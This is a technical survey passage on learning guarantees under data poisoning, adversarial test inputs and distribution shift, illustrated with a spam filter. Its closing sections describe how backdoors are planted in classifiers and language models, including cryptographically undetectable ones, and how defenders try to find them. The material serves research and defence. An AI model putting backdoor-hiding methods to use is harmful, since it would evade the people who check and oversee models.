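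A guarantee may rest on very few examples. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) look for the smallest part of the training set that proves an answer correct. To prove that a message at 0.60 is spam despite two possible corruptions, the company needs only three training messages labelled spam, at 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60. Any threshold that classified the new message as good would get all three wrong, and at most two can be corrupt. Some simple classes need much longer proofs. If exactly one of 1,000 senders is a spammer, proving who it is by elimination takes an example from each of the other 999, or three from each if two examples may be corrupt.

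Blum and colleagues also calculate how much data an input needs before it gets a guarantee. Let ε_x be the smallest share of ordinary inputs on which a classifier can differ from the true rule while mislabelling x. With b possible corruptions and VC dimension d, a sufficient number of examples is of order

$$\frac{b+d\log(1/\varepsilon_x)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_x},$$

and no general bound can be lower by more than a constant factor. If scores are evenly spread, ε_x is about 10% for a message at 0.60 and 1% for one at 0.515. The second message therefore needs at least ten times as much data, so borderline messages are the last to get a guarantee.

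### Integrity is absolute, availability is not

If its assumptions hold, the robustly-reliable learner gives complete integrity to a company that acts only on answers guaranteed at the level it needs. No attack within budget can make such an answer wrong, even an attack designed for a single message. An attacker can still remove guarantees. For example, a bidder who knows that a rival's message will score 0.47 can relabel two training messages so that the rival's message falls in the doubtful zone. The rival's bid then arrives late if the company sends messages without a guarantee to staff for checking, or is lost if the company discards them.

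*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) showed a similar danger in neural networks that use certificates against altered test inputs. The attacks changed the training objective or poisoned the data to plant backdoors that made the certifier abstain. According to the paper, a fallback such as human review must be able to handle the system's full load, and forced abstention needs worst-case limits.

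The robustly-reliable region provides such a limit for poisoning, and a company can estimate it from the data it received. Balcan and colleagues prove that the region includes every input that all classifiers with an error of at most 3η on S' label the same way. If the company in the threshold example happened to receive clean data, the thresholds with up to six errors would run from 0.44 to 0.57. The company could then promise that no two-corruption attack would remove the guarantee from the other 87% of the line, compared with a true figure of 91%.

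Much of the loss of availability comes from guarding against an attack, whether or not one happens. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) studies an attacker who can add training examples but can't change or remove any. Added examples can only increase a classifier's error count, so the learner never keeps more classifiers than it would with clean data. An attacker trying to reduce availability therefore does best by adding nothing. In the threshold example, the learner would withhold its guarantee on 5% of the line if nobody attacked, and on no more than that if someone did.

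### When the true rule is not in the class

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the true rule is in the class. Suppose messages scoring between 0.201 and 0.209 are also spam, perhaps because one spammer's template produces those scores. No training message falls in that range. The learner considers only thresholds, so even without an attack it wrongly labels a message at 0.205 as good and reports that this answer tolerates 29 corruptions.

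Balcan and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for classes with no perfect classifier. The company sets a tolerance ν, and the learner keeps the classifiers that misclassify at most a share η + ν of S'. A guaranteed label then matches the prediction of every classifier in the class that misclassifies at most a share ν of the clean data, so it can be wrong only where all those classifiers are wrong too. The largest region where a learner can give this guarantee is the set of inputs that get the same label from every classifier that misclassifies at most a share 2η + ν of S.

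For example, suppose the training message at 0.20 really is spam. The best threshold now makes one error on the clean data, so the company sets ν to 1%. The doubtful zone is still 5% of the line with clean data and 9% across all attacks, but the learner would wrongly guarantee "good" for another message at 0.20. The company also has to know ν. If ν is too small, an attacker within budget may cause the learner to discard the best classifier, and if it is too large, the learner gives fewer guarantees. For the disputed newsletter that half the staff call spam, both labels have about 50% error, so a tolerance high enough to include either label leaves the learner with no guarantee.

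A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule, but it can also make the learner abstain more often. If the class contains every function on the line, classifiers that fit all the training data will disagree on every message outside it, so the learner must abstain on all of those messages. Blum and Saless address this by ranking classifiers by complexity. Given x and a number of corruptions b, their learner returns a label and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Some classifier of complexity c_low gives that label and makes at most b errors on S'. The label is correct if the attacker added at most b examples and the true rule's complexity is below c_high. When c_high is no greater than c_low, the learner is abstaining.

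One measure of a rule's complexity on a line is how many times the label switches. A threshold switches once, and the rule with the extra spam band switches three times. For the message at 0.205, with two corruptions allowed, the learner would return "good" with levels of 1 and 3. The answer is correct if the true rule switches fewer than three times, so the user can see the assumption that failed earlier. A company that allowed for three switches would get no guarantee for any message, because a narrow band around any score could reverse its label.

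Blum and Saless give an example in which the training labels switch seven times. If the data are clean, the learner's "positive" answer for a new point is correct for any true rule with fewer than nine switches. With two corruptions, the rule must have fewer than five switches, and with five corruptions, fewer than two. With six corruptions, neither label has a guarantee.

If the true rule switches c times, on the order of (b + 1)c/u examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to leave at most a share u of inputs without a guarantee. This requires enough data on each side of every switch. The narrow spam band doesn't meet that condition because it contains no training messages.

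Another measure, which works in any number of dimensions, treats a rule as simpler if its boundary is farther from the test input. For a message at 0.40 and two corruptions, the learner measures the distance to the third-closest good example, which is 0.01. The label "good" is then correct if the true boundary is more than 0.01 away. Neither this measure nor counting switches requires retraining, though counting switches requires the learner to prepare tables from the training data first. A third measure uses the smallest distance between the boundary and any training or test example. Under that measure, the best guarantee can be found efficiently with two labels, but finding it is NP-hard with three or more.

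### Altered test inputs and shifted distributions

A guarantee based on agreement among all the kept classifiers holds however the input was produced. Balcan and colleagues noted in 2022 that their learner therefore also handles an attacker who both poisons the training set and alters the test input, provided that "correct" means the true label of the altered input. The attacker may make the learner abstain but can't make it guarantee a wrong answer. They left open how often altering inputs could force an abstention.

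Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, study that question for clean training data. Their learner returns a label and a radius, and the label is correct if the attacker moved the input by less than the radius. The radius depends on what "correct" means. If it means the true label of the altered input, every input on which the classifiers agree has an unlimited radius. If it means the label of the original input, all the classifiers must give the same label to every input within the radius.

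In the threshold example with clean data, the company knows that the threshold is between 0.50 and 0.51. A message that arrives with a score of 0.54 has a radius of 0.03 under the second meaning, because an attacker would have had to move it at least that far from the uncertain zone. The 2023 paper also considers an attacker who disguises only unfavourable cases, such as a spammer who alters spam but has no reason to make good mail look like spam. A message that looks like spam then needs no radius.

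For availability, the useful measure is how many original inputs keep their guarantee after an attack. Balcan and colleagues call these inputs the safely-reliable region. For linear classifiers on the smooth distributions mentioned above, an attacker who moves inputs by up to r can remove guarantees from at most a fraction of about 2r of the inputs, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. This bound uses the true label of the altered input and does not cover poisoning. In the threshold example, poisoning with two corruptions can put any score between 0.46 and 0.55 in doubt, so an attacker who can also move a score by 0.03 can threaten messages from 0.43 to 0.58, or 15% of the line.

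The guarantees also still hold when the distribution of inputs changes, even if the training and test inputs don't overlap, as long as the true rule stays the same. The change can affect how often the learner abstains. If 30% of next month's mail scores between 0.48 and 0.53, the learner in the poisoning example could withhold its guarantee on 30% of messages instead of 5%. For clean training data, the 2023 paper bounds this loss with a coefficient that measures how much classifiers that nearly agree on the old inputs can disagree on the new ones. The paper leaves open how to apply the method efficiently to neural networks.

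### Mail that arrives in a stream

More recent work doesn't separate training from use. In a model that Goel and colleagues introduced, a learner receives T messages one at a time and either answers or abstains on each. An attacker can write any number of these messages, and the rest are ordinary. The learner later sees every message's true label, so the attacker can choose misleading messages but can't mislabel them. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the message was ordinary.

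Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that the total number of wrong answers and wrongful abstentions over T inputs can reach the order of √T, even for a class with VC dimension 1. Suppose a million messages arrive in 1,000 batches of 1,000. One batch, chosen at random, contains ordinary mail, and the attacker makes the other 999 look equally ordinary. Each abstention has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongful. In each batch, about one message in 1,000 has the rarer label, and earlier batches do not help the learner recognise it. Answering is therefore about as risky as abstaining, and over the million messages the learner can expect wrong answers and wrongful abstentions to total on the order of 1,000.

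A learner can choose which kind of error to make. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show that for any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can achieve

$$\text{wrong answers}=O(T^{\alpha}),\qquad \text{wrongful abstentions}=O(d\,T^{1-\alpha}).$$

They prove that this is the best possible trade-off, up to constants, against an attacker who writes all the messages in advance. Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and a million messages, α = 1/2 gives about 1,000 wrong answers and 10,000 wrongful abstentions. Choosing α = 1/4 reduces the wrong answers to about 32 but increases the wrongful abstentions to about 316,000, so improving integrity can greatly reduce availability.

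The trade-off nearly disappears if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary mail. It can recognise when a message would be unusual for ordinary mail, and abstaining on such messages leads to few wrongful abstentions. In the same example, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee at most 480 wrong answers and, on average, at most two wrongful abstentions, even if the attacker reacts to the learner's earlier answers.

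Some tasks also become possible only when the learner may abstain. Earlier work had shown that a learner that must always answer can't reliably learn to divide a plane with a straight line if an attacker may add correctly labelled examples to cause an error on one test input. Edelman and Goel showed that a learner that may abstain can keep the total number of errors in the streaming model to about T^(2/3), and Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to about √T, up to logarithmic factors. The two settings differ because the streaming model counts errors over all messages, not on one chosen input. An attacker who sends thousands of messages to block a single bid barely affects that total, although the bidder still loses the contract.

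## Refusing test inputs that the training data do not cover

The first section described a filter that is trained only on English mail and then receives a message in Finnish. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness for such cases. In its setting, the training set is clean, the test inputs can be anything, and the learner may refuse to classify some of them.

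### Why the definition has no perturbation radius

The standard definition considers only test inputs within ε of an ordinary one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that many troublesome inputs are much farther away. Spammers get explicit images past detectors by adding obvious distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Inputs can also change without an attacker. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19 in its training data, though signs of the disease are plainly visible in many scans.

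If no radius limits how far an attacker can change an input, a learner that must always answer can guarantee very little. Test inputs may come from a region with no training examples, and an attacker who finds one misclassified input can send it repeatedly. *Beyond Perturbations* therefore requires the learner to answer nearly all inputs drawn from P, the distribution of training inputs, and allows it to refuse others. An answer is correct if it matches the true label of the input as received, including any changes the attacker made. The rule f that determines true labels must stay the same between training and use.

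### Errors and refusals

Let Q be the distribution of test inputs, which may differ from P in any way, and let h be the trained filter. The definition limits two quantities:

$$\text{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[\text{the learner accepts } x \text{ and } h(x)\neq f(x)\big],\qquad \text{rej}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\text{the learner refuses } x\big].$$

For every P, every Q and every rule f in its class, a PQ learner keeps both quantities small with high probability. The first measures integrity, and the second measures availability for people who send ordinary mail.

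This is a weaker form of integrity than the guarantees for single answers in the previous section. An error rate of 1% allows 10,000 wrong answers in a million messages, and a spammer may need only one. The rate is also measured over all test inputs, including refused ones. If a filter refuses 90% of its mail and has an error rate of 5%, half of the answers it gives are wrong.

Refusals are counted on P, even though users care about the mail they send now, because no learner can limit refusals on every Q. For example, if all of next month's mail is in Finnish, the filter may have to refuse all of it.

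### How Rejectron chooses what to refuse

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training messages, a batch of n unlabelled test messages and a tolerance r. It works as follows:

1. Train a filter h by choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the training messages.
2. Find a classifier c in the same class that agrees with h on every training message and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test messages as possible.
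3. If they disagree on more than a share r of the batch, refuse every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label everything that is left.

Step 2 takes one ordinary training run. The learner builds a list in which each training message appears n + 1 times with h's label, and each remaining test message appears once with the opposite label. The classifier with the fewest errors on this list is c.

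Suppose the company scores messages from 0 to 1, as in the previous section, but now a message is spam if its score falls inside one unknown interval. The 100 training messages score 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1.00, and all are good, so h labels everything good. The test batch has 60 messages spread along the line and 40 that score between 0.201 and 0.209. With a tolerance of 5%, Rejectron finds that labeling an interval between 0.20 and 0.21 as spam fits the training data as well as h does and changes the labels of at least 40 test messages. It therefore refuses to label messages in that interval. No other gap between training scores contains more than five test messages, so it stops and labels the rest good.

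The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule f agrees with h on all the training messages, so f is one of the candidates for c. If h were wrong on more than 5% of the batch, Rejectron could not stop, because f would disagree with h often enough to cause another round of refusals. The limit holds for every batch, even if the attacker knows the training data, the filter and the algorithm.

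Rejectron is unlikely to refuse much ordinary mail. Each round removes more than a share r of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/r rounds, and a few classifiers can describe the region it refuses. Rejectron also never refuses a training message. A region that simple is unlikely to contain much ordinary mail if it contains none of many training messages.

The same argument works if an attacker adds correctly labelled messages to the training set, provided that n untampered ones remain and the learner repeats each training message often enough in step 2. This covers the spammer in the first section, who planted ten harmless messages and later sent adverts from the same address. The company's true policy matches the labels on those ten messages but classifies the adverts differently from the filter. If there are more adverts than the tolerance allows, Rejectron must refuse enough of them to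 bring the errors within it. The guarantee does not cover wrong labels or deleted examples.

### What the bound gives for the ten-word filters

For a class with VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues set the tolerance to

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rej_P is at most r and err_Q is at most 2r. The ten-word filters from the targeted-poisoning section have d = 10. With δ = 1%, the limits are:

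| Training messages, with as many test messages | Refusals of ordinary mail | Errors on test mail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84% | no useful limit |
| 100,000 | 9.9% | 20% |
| 10 million | 1.2% | 2.3% |

These limits apply to future mail from P and Q. For the batch that Rejectron has already seen, a separate analysis gives a limit of 5.9% on both errors and refusals with 100,000 messages. The company can change r to lower one limit, but this raises the other. Lowering the limit on errors in the batch to 1%, for example, raises the limit on refusals to 35%.

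Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, needs far less data. Its error falls in proportion to d/n, while errors and refusals here fall in proportion to √(d/n). Cutting them to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many messages. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

Label noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best filter in the class is wrong on 1% of both training and test mail, then for some classes no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals together average less than about 3.5%. Even with unlimited data, Rejectron guarantees only that errors stay below about 30% and refusals below about 57%.

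### Why the learner needs unlabelled test inputs

Without the test batch, the company could not know which gap between training scores to refuse, because the spam interval might lie in any of them. If the filter labels messages in a gap, it may label them wrongly, and the attacker can send all their messages there. If it refuses every gap, it refuses nearly all ordinary mail, because new messages seldom have the same score as old ones. More training messages narrow the gaps but do not solve the problem. Intervals are therefore impossible to learn in this sense without unlabelled test inputs, although their VC dimension is only 2. Thresholds are easier because all thresholds that fit the training data agree outside a single gap, which the learner can refuse in advance.

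Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this problem using handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image. SelectiveNet, then a leading method for deciding when to abstain, misclassified the copies because its rule for abstaining did not depend on the test set. A simpler algorithm related to Rejectron refused images that a second classifier could distinguish from the training images. It achieved low error while refusing few ordinary letters.

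Later work has mostly studied how fast such learners can be. Rejectron has to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be very slow even for simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replaced this search with the easier task of learning when only one kind of label may be noisy. They also proved that PQ learning is no easier than that task.

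A company might settle for a cruder learner that either accepts a whole batch or refuses all of it. This would harm availability, because one spam campaign could hold up a day's mail. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that any fast learner that refuses whole batches, and works for every training distribution, can be turned into a fast learner that refuses individual messages. The company therefore gains nothing fundamental by settling for the cruder one. When the cruder learner refuses a batch, it has detected a difference between that batch and the training mail. The conversion uses many such differences to divide the possible inputs into regions, and the new learner refuses only messages in regions where test mail greatly outnumbers training mail.

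The result also suggests that both kinds of learner are slow for linear classifiers, because a fast one would solve a longstanding open problem about learning logical formulas. Klivans and colleagues found that a learner can learn linear classifiers quickly if, before receiving the test batch, it can get the true labels of inputs it chooses.

### When messages arrive one at a time

A mail filter usually has to handle each message before seeing the rest of the batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the streaming model from the previous section for this reason. Each message, whether ordinary or inserted by an attacker, is a test input when it arrives and a training example afterwards, so the model covers attacks at both training and test time.

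Receiving the true label after each decision makes up for not seeing the test inputs in advance. In the interval example, the filter can answer "good" whenever the nearest known messages on both sides are good. The filter can make only one mistake this way, because the mistake reveals where the spam interval is. A filter that had to avoid all mistakes would abstain on every new score until it had received some spam.

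Goel and colleagues extend this idea to any class with finite VC dimension d, if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary mail. Let V be the set of classifiers that fit the labels so far, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that the classifiers in V can label k random ordinary messages in every possible way. For each new message, the learner calculates what fraction of ρ_k would remain if the message were good, and what fraction if it were spam. If both are at least 60%, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label that leaves more, so a wrong answer removes over 40% of ρ_k. The learner starts with k = d and lowers k as ρ_k becomes negligible. Over T messages, it makes about d² log T wrong answers and at most 6d wrongful abstentions on average. For d = 10 and a million messages, that is roughly 1,400 wrong answers and at most 60 wrongful abstentions.

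Blanchard and colleagues reduced these to the 480 and two given in the previous section by combining all values of k in one sum:

$$\Theta(V)=\sum_{k=0}^{d}\beta^k\rho_k(V).$$

This sum starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1. Each wrong answer reduces it by at least a quarter, so there can be at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) wrong answers. The average number of wrongful abstentions is at most 2T/β, and setting β = T gives the figures above.

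If the learner does not know the distribution, it cannot safely estimate ρ_k from past mail, because an attacker can send many copies of a message whose label is already known. Leaving out any one copy creates no doubt about its label, so the copies make the learner's uncertainty look smaller than it is. Goel and colleagues solved this problem only for classes with VC dimension 1 and for rectangles, with √T wrong answers and wrongful abstentions in total, up to logarithmic factors.

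Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension. Both kinds of error grow roughly as T^(3/4). Later in 2026, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total error to the order of √(dT) by counting the sets of past messages whose labels are still in doubt, instead of estimating probabilities. For d = 10 and a million messages, that is about 3,200 errors, ignoring constants. The rate is essentially the same when the learner never sees the true label of a message it refused, as would happen if nobody at the company opened refused mail.

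Both of these results assume that the attacker writes the inserted messages in advance. The 2026 guarantees cover an attacker who reacts to the filter only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. Blanchard and colleagues' bound for that case includes a factor of log⁵ T, so for a stream of a million messages, the bound is more than a million. Noisy labels are also largely unexplored. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) handles random label errors for thresholds when the distribution of ordinary mail is known.

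### Legitimate users with unusual inputs

The main objection to all these definitions is that an unusual message may come from a legitimate user. In the interval example, Rejectron would refuse the 40 messages between 0.201 and 0.209 whether they were a spam campaign or a supplier's newsletter in a new format. In the streaming model, a customer's message that does not come from the ordinary distribution counts as an insertion, so refusing it carries no penalty.

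Goldwasser and colleagues do limit refusals on test mail, but the limit depends on how different that mail is:

$$\text{rej}_Q\le \text{rej}_P+\text{distance between } P \text{ and } Q.$$

The distance here is the smallest share of ordinary mail that would have to change to turn P into Q. Suppose the company opens an office in Finland, and 30% of its mail is now in Finnish. With 100,000 training messages, the filter may refuse up to about 40% of all mail, which could include all the mail from Finland. If P and Q have nothing in common, the limit is 100%.

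Even inputs that are represented in the training data may be refused, because rej_P is an average. With ten million training messages, the filter may refuse up to 1.2% of ordinary mail. If Finnish customers send 1% of that mail, the filter could refuse all their messages and stay within the limit. The company can check for this by measuring refusals separately for each group on held-out labelled mail, but the definition does not require it to.

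An attacker can also use the rule to block a particular person. A bidder who knows that a rival's message will score 0.205 can send enough messages with similar scores to make Rejectron refuse the interval containing that score. Rejectron then refuses the rival's bid, although the limit on rej_P still holds because the interval contains only about 1% of ordinary mail.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that PQ learning should not be used for tasks such as classifying gender from photographs, where commercial systems were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, because refusing some groups more often than others can also do harm. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, even if it costs more, or not using machine learning at all. They also warn that the option to refuse could give designers an excuse not to collect such data, and that a refusal may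 withhold a correct answer. But a refusal may be better for an underrepresented user than a wrong answer, especially if a person then reviews the case.

One way to account for the harm is to add a fixed penalty for every refusal, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) do in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. Their learner's guaranteed loss exceeds the usual bound by that penalty times the distance between P and Q. If a refusal is penalized a tenth as much as an error and the distance is 30%, the extra loss is equivalent to errors on 3% of messages. Refusing unusual users therefore adds to the loss, but because the loss is an average, the guarantee does not protect any particular user.

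The company would serve the Finnish customers better if it added their mail to the training set, so that P included messages like theirs. It would then have to decide whose mail and whose labels to trust.

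## Backdoors and the question of which training data to trust

A backdoor attack combines a change to the training data with a change to the test input. Suppose a company trains a classifier on the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10. An attacker pastes a red square into a corner of 500 of them, 1% of the training set, and labels all 500 "dog". The model learns to treat the square as a sign of a dog. Its answer for a photograph of a horse then depends on both changes:

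| Training set | Photograph of a horse | Same photograph with a red square |
|---|---|---|
| Clean set S | horse | horse |
| Corrupted set S' | horse | dog |

A definition that covers only training data misses this attack, because both models recognise the plain photograph. A definition that covers only test inputs also misses it, because the square doesn't mislead the model the company meant to train. As with the spammer's address, a tester would have to guess the mark to catch the corrupted model. The template in the first section covers all four cases, and RAB and BagFlip certify robustness against some small attacks that change both training data and test inputs.

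*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) reports a CIFAR-10 test in which the attacker altered and relabelled 1.5% of the training images. The model still classified 86.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 19.9% when the trigger was added. The attack compromised integrity, since anyone who knew the trigger could make the model misclassify most images, but it barely reduced availability.

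### Two histories of the same training set

The template measures an attack relative to the clean set S, but the company has only S'. Suppose S' contains 500 correctly labelled photographs of dogs, each with a red square in the corner. An attacker may have added the squares, or the photographs may come from an animal shelter that stamps a red logo on its pictures, in which case S and S' are the same. The model learns the same link between squares and dogs either way. Any procedure that examines only S' must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

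Certificates of stability avoid this problem because they depend only on the number of changes, but a defender who wants to find and remove the planted examples has to face it.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to classify them as "cat". They also found a trigger that required no tampering, since adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural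 counterparts in models trained on clean data.

This argument rules out a detector that works for every dataset. It doesn't make every backdoor hard to find, because someone who looks at 500 horses and ships labelled "dog" will see that something is wrong. But that person is relying on an assumption, namely that labels should match the pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind four groups of defences:

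| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Planted examples stand apart in the model's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat is neither tiny nor out of place |
| Planted examples do not help the model with clean ones | Correctly labelled planted examples can help |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

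The voting method of Levine and Feizi depends on the last assumption for its accuracy, though its certificates hold without it.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other training examples have it. They use the model's margin in favour of the example's given label as the output. The feature's strength is

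$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of one more such example. For a successful backdoor, g is low when no training example has the trigger and high when all the planted ones are present, so it must rise steeply somewhere. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 models, usually on random halves of the training set, and used them to estimate how much each training example contributes to the model's output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly support one another, removed the 10% of examples that appeared most often in such groups (20% in one test), and retrained on the rest.

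In eight tests on CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, which assumes that training on planted examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the tests. The new defence did better in the other two, by 13 points in one case. In those two tests, the attacker had added the trigger to correctly labelled images without further disguise.

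The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in a test with 5% of the images poisoned. Half of the poisoned images were enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding one more made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was almost zero. Training on random samples of 30% of the data solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem using their knowledge of which images they had poisoned. A real defender would have to try several sample sizes without knowing which had worked.

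Later work supports the idea that poisoning often leaves traces, though it doesn't establish this assumption. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cite recent findings that even attacks with subtle triggers can leave planted examples separable inside the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what an attacker can hide by poisoning labels. The limit concerns triggers that are general rules, such as a style of writing, which a defender can't stop by blocking one phrase. If training on the attacker's examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many examples, correctly marked as triggering or not, can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

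Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The proof covers only reconstruction, not how to detect or remove a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who use the secret to design the poisoned inputs themselves. Most importantly, the defender needs examples that someone has marked as triggering, perhaps after an incident, and S' lacks this information.

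### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that pays an outside firm to train its classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the classification of any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the firm's model from an honestly trained one with more than negligible success. They proved two main results:

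- If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only query the model.
- If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case, a method called random Fourier features has a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data.

The second result covers networks with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training method on exactly the data the company supplied and tampers only with the random numbers. Because the training set is clean, a guarantee that covers every S' within budget does not rule out the attack unless it also covers the learner's random choices.

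The result also affects the standard test-time definition. Suppose an honest training procedure always produced models with a robust risk ρ of zero. If that procedure had an undetectable backdoor, the firm could return a model with a ρ of one, because the firm could alter any input to get a wrong answer. The company could not efficiently determine which model it had, so it could not reliably measure ρ, even though ρ would be well defined.

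An undetectable backdoor is not always powerful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 paper did not compare the firm's power with that of an attacker without the key. In the lattice-based construction, such an attacker can efficiently find even better alterations than the firm's. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that parts of the construction are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

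Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks, whose first layer is random and fixed. The trainer has a key for finding very different inputs that produce almost the same output, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. Apart from a small statistical difference, backdoored and honest models are indistinguishable even with unlimited computing power. This is possible because, as with the tennis ball, the weakness exists even if nobody planted it, so honest models contain such pairs too.

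Choudhary and colleagues extended provable undetectability to image classifiers used in practice, assuming that a standard statistical detection problem is hard. They compare the backdoored classifier with a slightly randomised version of the original, which they show gives the same answers as the original under a mild condition. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where random guessing scores 0. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on neutralising backdoors without finding them first.

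### Defendability as a game

Instead of asking whether a model contains a backdoor, a defender can ask whether the input in front of it is the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this task as a game. Their definition has no training set, and the attacker may modify the model in any way that keeps it inside a given class:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original model f.
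2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f\* that disagrees with f on x\* but on at most a share λ of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f\* and the trigger. It must say which.

A class of models is defendable, for a given λ and confidence level, if the defender has a strategy that wins against every attacker with at least that probability.

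The random trigger makes defence possible. Consider models that answer "yes" to exactly one input. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x\*, it could start with the model that answers "yes" only to x\* and return one that answers "yes" only to some other random input. The defender would see a model that answers "no" to x\*, exactly as in the honest case. This is the problem of S and S' again, because the defender can't tell from the final model which version came first. Requiring a random trigger makes the setting less realistic, since a real attacker would prefer to choose the trigger, such as the red square.

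With unlimited computing power, the defender's best strategy fails with a probability of order dλ, up to the point where random guessing does as well. Here d is the VC dimension and λ is the fraction of answers the attacker can change. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, trains many new models on small samples of them, and has the new models vote on the given input. The defender rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect model. Suppose d = 10 and the attacker can change 0.1% of answers. With about 200 inputs per sample, at most a fifth of the samples contain an altered answer, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 85% of the time. If the attacker can change only 0.01% of answers, the guarantee rises to about 98.5%.

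Some failures are unavoidable, as with the ten-word filters under targeted poisoning. If the trigger contains a rare word, the attacker can reverse the filter's label for that word, and the defender can only guess the original label.

Christiano and colleagues proved that when defenders have limited computing power, any efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function, and they conjecture that it is false more generally. The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and programs can be obfuscated in a strong cryptographic sense.

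Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, never repeating one on the same path. If trees are limited to 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely, at most 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf after 20 or more questions. Suppose the attacker may change the tree's output on at most one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) inputs. Singling out a typical trigger that precisely takes at least 20 questions in the backdoored tree, so the defender only has to count the questions and reject any input that takes 20 or more.

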